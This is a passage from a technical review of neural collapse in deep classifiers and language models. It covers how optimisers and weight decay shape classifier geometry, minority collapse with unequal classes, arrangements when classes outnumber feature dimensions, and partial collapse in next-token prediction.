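Sign descent also leaves out ε, which is usually 10⁻⁸. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that if AdamW converges, its weights satisfy

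λW = −G/(|G| + ε),

where G is the loss gradient and the operations apply to each entry separately. When the gradients are much smaller than ε, this becomes G + ελW ≈ 0, the condition for an L2 penalty of strength ελ. AdamW then comes to rest at the same points as penalised gradient descent, with an extremely weak penalty.

This can reverse the conclusion of the sign-descent theorem. In the same ten-class model with λ = 0.0005, solving the equation with ε = 10⁻⁸ gives column sums of about −1.4, compared with −16,000 when ε is zero. A sum of −1.4 is negligible next to the rest of the classifier, so NC3 holds almost exactly. With λ = 5, the gradients stay far above ε, and the original limit is accurate.

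This makes "cannot" too strong, but it should matter little in actual training. Under weak decoupled decay, a row sum that built up early takes about 1.4 million steps to halve at a step size of 0.001, or almost 3,000 epochs on FashionMNIST. Batch noise may also keep the gradients above ε.

### Balance when the optimiser rescales gradients

The shared vector also disturbs the balance between layers. If w̄ is the average row and W_c the centred classifier, then

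WᵀW = W_cᵀW_c + K w̄w̄ᵀ.

The last term makes the classifier larger than the loss requires, so an AdamW network can be unbalanced even if its centred classifier matches the layer below perfectly. With coupled Adam, the network is balanced if training converges, because every stationary point of the L2-penalised loss is balanced.

Before training converges, neither Adam nor AdamW follows the conservation law of gradient flow. If u and w are two positive numbers and the loss falls as their product rises, gradient flow keeps u² − w² constant. Sign descent raises both numbers at the same rate, so it keeps u − w constant. For example, starting from u = 3 and w = 1, it reaches u = 5 and w = 3, and u² − w² grows from 8 to 16. Decoupled decay makes u − w shrink as e^(−λt), so in this simple case it still balances the two numbers, though by a different law.

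Muon, a newer optimiser, sets all non-zero singular values of each layer's update to 1. For a single number this is the same as taking the sign, so the same calculation applies. For matrices, the outcome depends on how the singular directions of neighbouring layers line up. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* studies Muon, sign descent, Adam and Shampoo (which rescales whole matrices using past gradients) in deep linear networks without weight decay. In this setting, layers that start balanced stay balanced, but only under extra assumptions: their singular directions line up with the target, all layers start with the same optimiser state, and the updates preserve this alignment. For sign descent and Adam, the matrices must also be diagonal in the coordinates that the optimiser rescales.

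Kobayashi and colleagues come closest to a general result for training with weight decay. They show that, under decoupled decay with momentum and noise but without Adam's rescaling, the imbalance between two linear layers shrinks exponentially to a floor set by the gradients and the noise. In their AdamW experiments, stronger decay removed the imbalance sooner, which suggests that something similar happens with the rescaling, at least inside attention layers. Nobody has proved a corresponding law for AdamW or Muon in a network that classifies images.

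## Which geometry appears with unequal classes, too many classes or language data

The proof that penalised minimisers form a simplex frame relies on the symmetry between classes of equal size and needs at least K − 1 feature dimensions. The balance condition λ_W WᵀW = λ_H HHᵀ holds at every stationary point of the free-feature model, whatever the class sizes, feature dimension or labels. The angles between classes do depend on these, and without the symmetry they can also depend on the strength of the penalty.

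### Unequal class sizes

Thrampoulidis and colleagues solved the minimum-norm problem, in which every correct logit must exceed every wrong one by at least 1, for data with some large classes and some small ones. With at least K − 1 feature dimensions, the best logits are the same as for equal classes: 1 − 1/K for the correct class and −1/K for each of the others. The logit matrix Ẑ is therefore the one-hot label matrix with 1/K subtracted from every entry. Class sizes change only how Ẑ splits into classifier and features:

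WWᵀ = (ẐẐᵀ)^(1/2) and HᵀH = (ẐᵀẐ)^(1/2).

The singular value decomposition of Ẑ determines every length and angle. When the classes are the same size, all K − 1 singular values are √n and the geometry is a simplex frame, but the singular values differ from one another when the classes are unequal in size.

Take the paper's own example, with two classes of 50 examples and two of 5. The singular values are √50 ≈ 7.07 for the direction that separates the two large classes, √27.5 ≈ 5.24 for large against small, and √5 ≈ 2.24 for the two small classes. This gives:

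| | Two large classes | Two small classes | Four equal classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of a classifier row | 4.85 | 2.43 | same for all |
| Squared length of a feature vector | 0.118 | 0.271 | same for all |
| Cosine between the two classifier rows | −0.46 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between the two class means | −0.19 | −0.65 | −0.33 |
| Cosine between a row and its class mean | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1 |

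The lengths differ because the sum of squares includes each classifier row once but a large class's feature vector 50 times. For a large class, a long row with short features therefore reaches the required logits with a smaller sum of squares. NC1 still holds, and so does balance, with ‖W‖² and ‖H‖² both at 14.55. NC2 fails, and NC3 holds only roughly.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues also trained ResNet18 on versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST with unequal class sizes. The networks came closer to this geometry than to a simplex frame, but the match got worse as the imbalance grew, and it was worse for the features than for the classifier.

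### The penalty can merge rare classes

With more than two classes of unequal size, the penalised solution reaches the label-matrix geometry only in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. In the proof by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, the loss gradient at any positive multiple of Ẑ is also a multiple of Ẑ, so the stationarity conditions can hold only if all the singular values are equal.

Solving the penalised problem for the four classes above shows the effect. The cosine between the two small classes' rows approaches 0.08 as the penalty goes to zero, and is 0.17 when √(λ_Wλ_H) is 0.001 and 0.34 when it is 0.01. The two rows become identical at 0.0203, and all the logits are zero at 0.0643.

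The merging point has a simple formula. Suppose the small classes have n_B examples each and the logits do not yet distinguish them. Starting to separate them lowers the average loss by √n_B/N for each unit added to the nuclear norm, and each such unit costs √(λ_Wλ_H). The small classes therefore merge exactly when

√n_B/N ≤ √(λ_Wλ_H).

For the class sizes in Hong and Ling's threshold experiment, this happens at 0.0045, less than half the value at which all logits vanish. With seven classes of 5,000 examples, three small classes and the penalties from the earlier worked example, one example per small class is enough to keep the small ones apart. If both penalties were ten times stronger, the small classes would merge when they had 61 examples or fewer each.

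Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, discovered this effect and named it minority collapse. Their layer-peeled model is a free-feature model with caps in place of penalties. One cap limits the average squared length of the classifier rows, and the other limits the squared length of the features, averaged first within each class and then across classes. In numerical solutions, the rows of the rare classes moved closer together as the imbalance grew and coincided at a finite ratio of class sizes. Tighter caps lowered that ratio. The paper's theorem covers only the limit of infinite imbalance.

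To test the prediction, Fang and colleagues trained VGG13 on CIFAR-10 with seven full classes and three reduced ones, at weight decays of 0.0005 and 0.005. The rare classes merged at a smaller imbalance under the stronger decay. Their model's merging point was accurate, but its caps came from the norms of the trained networks, so the point was not predicted from the decay alone. In ResNet18 with the same seven large classes and a decay of 0.0005, the rare classes merged only at an imbalance ratio of 5,000, which leaves one image per rare class.

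Minority collapse destroys part of neural collapse. A network whose rare classes share one classifier row cannot distinguish them even on the training images, so it never reaches the terminal phase. Fang and colleagues partly undid the damage by showing the network rare examples more often. On FashionMNIST with an imbalance ratio of 1,000, this raised VGG11's test accuracy on five rare classes from 20% to 57%.

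Weight decay isn't the only reason rare classes end up close together. In the label-matrix geometry, which assumes a vanishing penalty, the cosine between small classes' rows also approaches 1 as the imbalance grows, but slowly. With ten classes, half of them small, the cosine is 0.34 at an imbalance ratio of 100 and 0.87 at a ratio of 10,000.

### More classes than the feature space can hold

If K is larger than d + 1, some other arrangement has to replace the simplex frame. Most of the theory for this case fixes every feature vector and classifier row at length 1 and divides the logits by a temperature. A low temperature makes the logits large, so it has roughly the same effect as a weak penalty in other settings.

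Jiang and colleagues showed in 2024 that as the temperature goes to zero, the best classifier rows form what they call a softmax code. A softmax code places points on a sphere so that the smallest distance from any point to a weighted average of the others is as large as possible. For K up to d + 1, softmax codes are simplex frames. In two dimensions they are regular polygons, the shape that many layers can produce even when more dimensions are available.

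Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, settled the cases from K = d + 2 to K = 2d. In this range some pair of vectors must have a cosine of at least 0, and they prove that the softmax codes are exactly the arrangements in which no pair has a cosine above 0. For example, any K of the 2d vectors that point in the positive or negative direction along a coordinate axis form such an arrangement. They also prove that at the zero-temperature limit every feature vector equals its classifier row. NC1 and the alignment between features and classifier therefore still hold, but the equal angles of NC2 do not.

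Unlike simplex frames, these codes are not all rotations of one another. Six classes in four dimensions can form either a tetrahedron plus a pair of opposite vectors perpendicular to it, or two equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes. Both arrangements have a largest cosine of 0, and both satisfy balance because features and rows coincide.

The temperature determines which of the tied codes has the lowest cross-entropy. Alcala and colleagues prove that, among softmax codes with matching features, cross-entropy is lowest for one large simplex plus opposite pairs when the temperature is low enough, and for simplices of nearly equal size when it is high enough. For the six classes, their formula puts the switch at a temperature of about 0.51, where the correct class has a probability of about two thirds. A confident classifier is well below that temperature, so the tetrahedron and pair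 should have the lower loss, but the difference is small. At a temperature of 0.2, the loss is 0.0203 for the tetrahedron and pair and 0.0211 for two triangles.

The comparison leaves out arrangements that are not softmax codes, and one of them might do better at a positive temperature. It also uses fixed lengths instead of penalties. With penalties, the rows in the tetrahedron and the rows in the pair could have different lengths, so the switching point might change.

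### What changes with language data

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. Given a context, it predicts the next token. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four ways in which this task departs from the conditions for neural collapse. Their dataset, TinyStories, consists of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it illustrates all four:

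- The vocabulary is much larger than the feature dimension. The stories use 29,233 different tokens, while the models had between 64 and 1,024 feature dimensions.
- The same context can have several valid continuations. More than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only three quarters of those cases.
- Token frequencies are very unequal. The average token occurs about 16,000 times, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.
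- Training makes few passes over the data, usually far too few to reach a terminal phase.

The second difference rules out exact NC1 for any model that predicts well. After "Once upon a time", the loss is lowest when the model gives the comma a probability of 0.75. In other contexts followed by a comma, the best probability may be 0.99 or 0.1. If all these contexts had the same feature vector, the model would give them the same probabilities. This is why the collapse theorem for deep transformers doesn't cover next-token prediction.

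Repeated contexts also weaken the tendency of logits to grow without limit. If the comma has probability 0.75, its log-odds against all other tokens combined are finite, at log 3 ≈ 1.1. Training still lowers logits without limit only for tokens that never follow the context.

### Weight decay in small language models

Wu and Papyan trained transformers with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories for 1, 3 or 10 epochs. They used 30 width-depth combinations and weight decays of 0.0005 and 0.1. None of the models fully collapsed. Larger and longer-trained models had lower NC1, and their decisions agreed more often with the nearest class mean. Their token means also spread more evenly over the sphere, but the angles between them became less equal as the models grew. Alignment between classifier rows and token means improved with training but showed no clear trend with size.

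The collapse properties developed more strongly with a decay of 0.1 than with 0.0005. An earlier set of models trained without decay looked very similar to the models at 0.0005, but this is weak evidence about whether decay matters, because a decay of 0.0005 may have had almost no effect. As an illustration, if the decay is decoupled and the step size averages 0.0001, a decay of 0.0005 shrinks a weight that gets no loss gradient by 0.7% over ten epochs at batch size 16 (about 143,000 steps). A decay of 0.1 shrinks it by 76%.

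This comparison comes closest to isolating weight decay in a language model. It supports the claim that strong decay promotes partial collapse, but only one of the strengths tested could have had much effect, so it can't show at what strength the benefit ends.

The trend in NC1 with model size is less secure. Wu and Papyan divided the within-class variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling the length of every feature vector cuts their metric to a quarter without changing the geometry. They also found that token means grew longer with width and training. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, reports that a metric like this created a false scaling trend in an earlier version of that study. This dependence on feature length is a less likely explanation for the effect of decay, since stronger decay would usually shorten the features and so raise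 the metric.

### Why features stay spread out in large models

Abrahao measured 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and split the variance of their features into shares that do not depend on scale. By this measure the models are far from NC1, because differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79% to 91% of the variance in 13 models and 69% in the other. This share showed no consistent trend with model size.

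Abrahao argues that this variation is useful information and not unfinished collapse. The mathematical part of the argument concerns two tokens, a and b, in the same category. Let u be the difference between their classifier rows, q̄ the average probability of a when one of the two comes next, and I the information that the context gives about which one it will be. The features of these contexts must then have a variance of at least

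16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / ‖u‖².

If context matters, the gap between the two logits must vary, which in a linear classifier requires the features to vary. Suppose a and b are equally common overall, but each context makes one of them 90% likely. Then I is 0.37 and the bound is 1.47/‖u‖². Halving the length of u quadruples the bound, so weight decay that shortens the classifier rows raises the minimum spread of the features within a category.

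The bound is loose. In 286 token pairs from four models, the median variance of the logit gap was 21 times the minimum the theorem requires. The bound also applies to a category of tokens as a whole, so the features for each token could still collapse to a point if every context had only one valid continuation. For individual tokens, the ambiguity of the next token is the more direct obstacle to collapse.

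Abrahao also derives an effect of weight decay that depends on the size of the vocabulary within each category. If a category S contains |S| tokens with average classifier row w̄, then

Σ ‖w_c‖² = |S| ‖w̄‖² + Σ ‖w_c − w̄‖²,

where both sums run over the tokens c in S. Decay on single tokens thus penalises the average row in proportion to the number of different tokens in the category, however often they occur. A category of 10,000 nouns pays a thousand times as much for the same average row as a category of ten determiners. In a simplified model with two categories, the lengths of the average rows are inversely proportional to the number of tokens.

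In the classifiers of four pretrained models, categories with more tokens had shorter average rows in all 24 combinations of model, vocabulary coverage and number of categories, but the relation was much weaker than inverse proportion. Averaging alone could also produce it, because the mean of many vectors that point in different directions tends to be shorter than the mean of a few. Abrahao did not train any models without decay and does not settle what role the optimiser plays, so the pattern is consistent with an effect of decay but doesn't establish one.

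### Meaning first, labels later

Shared continuations are one reason language models place contexts with similar meanings close together; labels alone don't explain it. According to work by Zhao and Thrampoulidis, including *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), when contexts have several possible next tokens, the geometry is determined by the singular vectors and values of a matrix that records which tokens follow which contexts. Contexts with the same continuations get similar features. This extends the label-matrix geometry for unequal classes to contexts with more than one label.

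However, long contexts rarely repeat, so most have only one observed continuation. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) builds artificial languages in which every context has only one. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs describes a colour and a shape, and each of the eight combinations has its own label. Under neural collapse, "red circle" would be as far from "red square" as from "blue star".

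Small transformers trained on this language first grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. Over 10,000 epochs, the grouping faded and the features moved towards a simplex frame. Wider and deeper models showed both stages more clearly, so a lack of dimensions did not cause the early grouping. In a second language with very unequal label frequencies, the features moved towards the label-matrix geometry, but some other structure remained.

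The training details specify Adam with no weight decay, and the experiments did not vary weight decay. But the accompanying theory shows that some control of feature size matters. In a simplified model that adds one vector per input token, the features approach a simplex frame if the model rescales each feature vector to length 1. Without rescaling, the features stay grouped by meaning. Inputs that share tokens share weights, so the model can't place their features independently.

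Language models usually see most of their data once or a few times rather than 10,000 times, and their categories develop differently. In the Pythia models that Abrahao tracked through training, the share of variance that lies between categories rose to between 0.15 and 0.21 within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 0.06. In four of six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a model from another family, showed a similar rise, fall and partial recovery. Grouping by meaning therefore did not disappear over these training runs, but they provide little evidence about the effect of thousands of passes over the same text.
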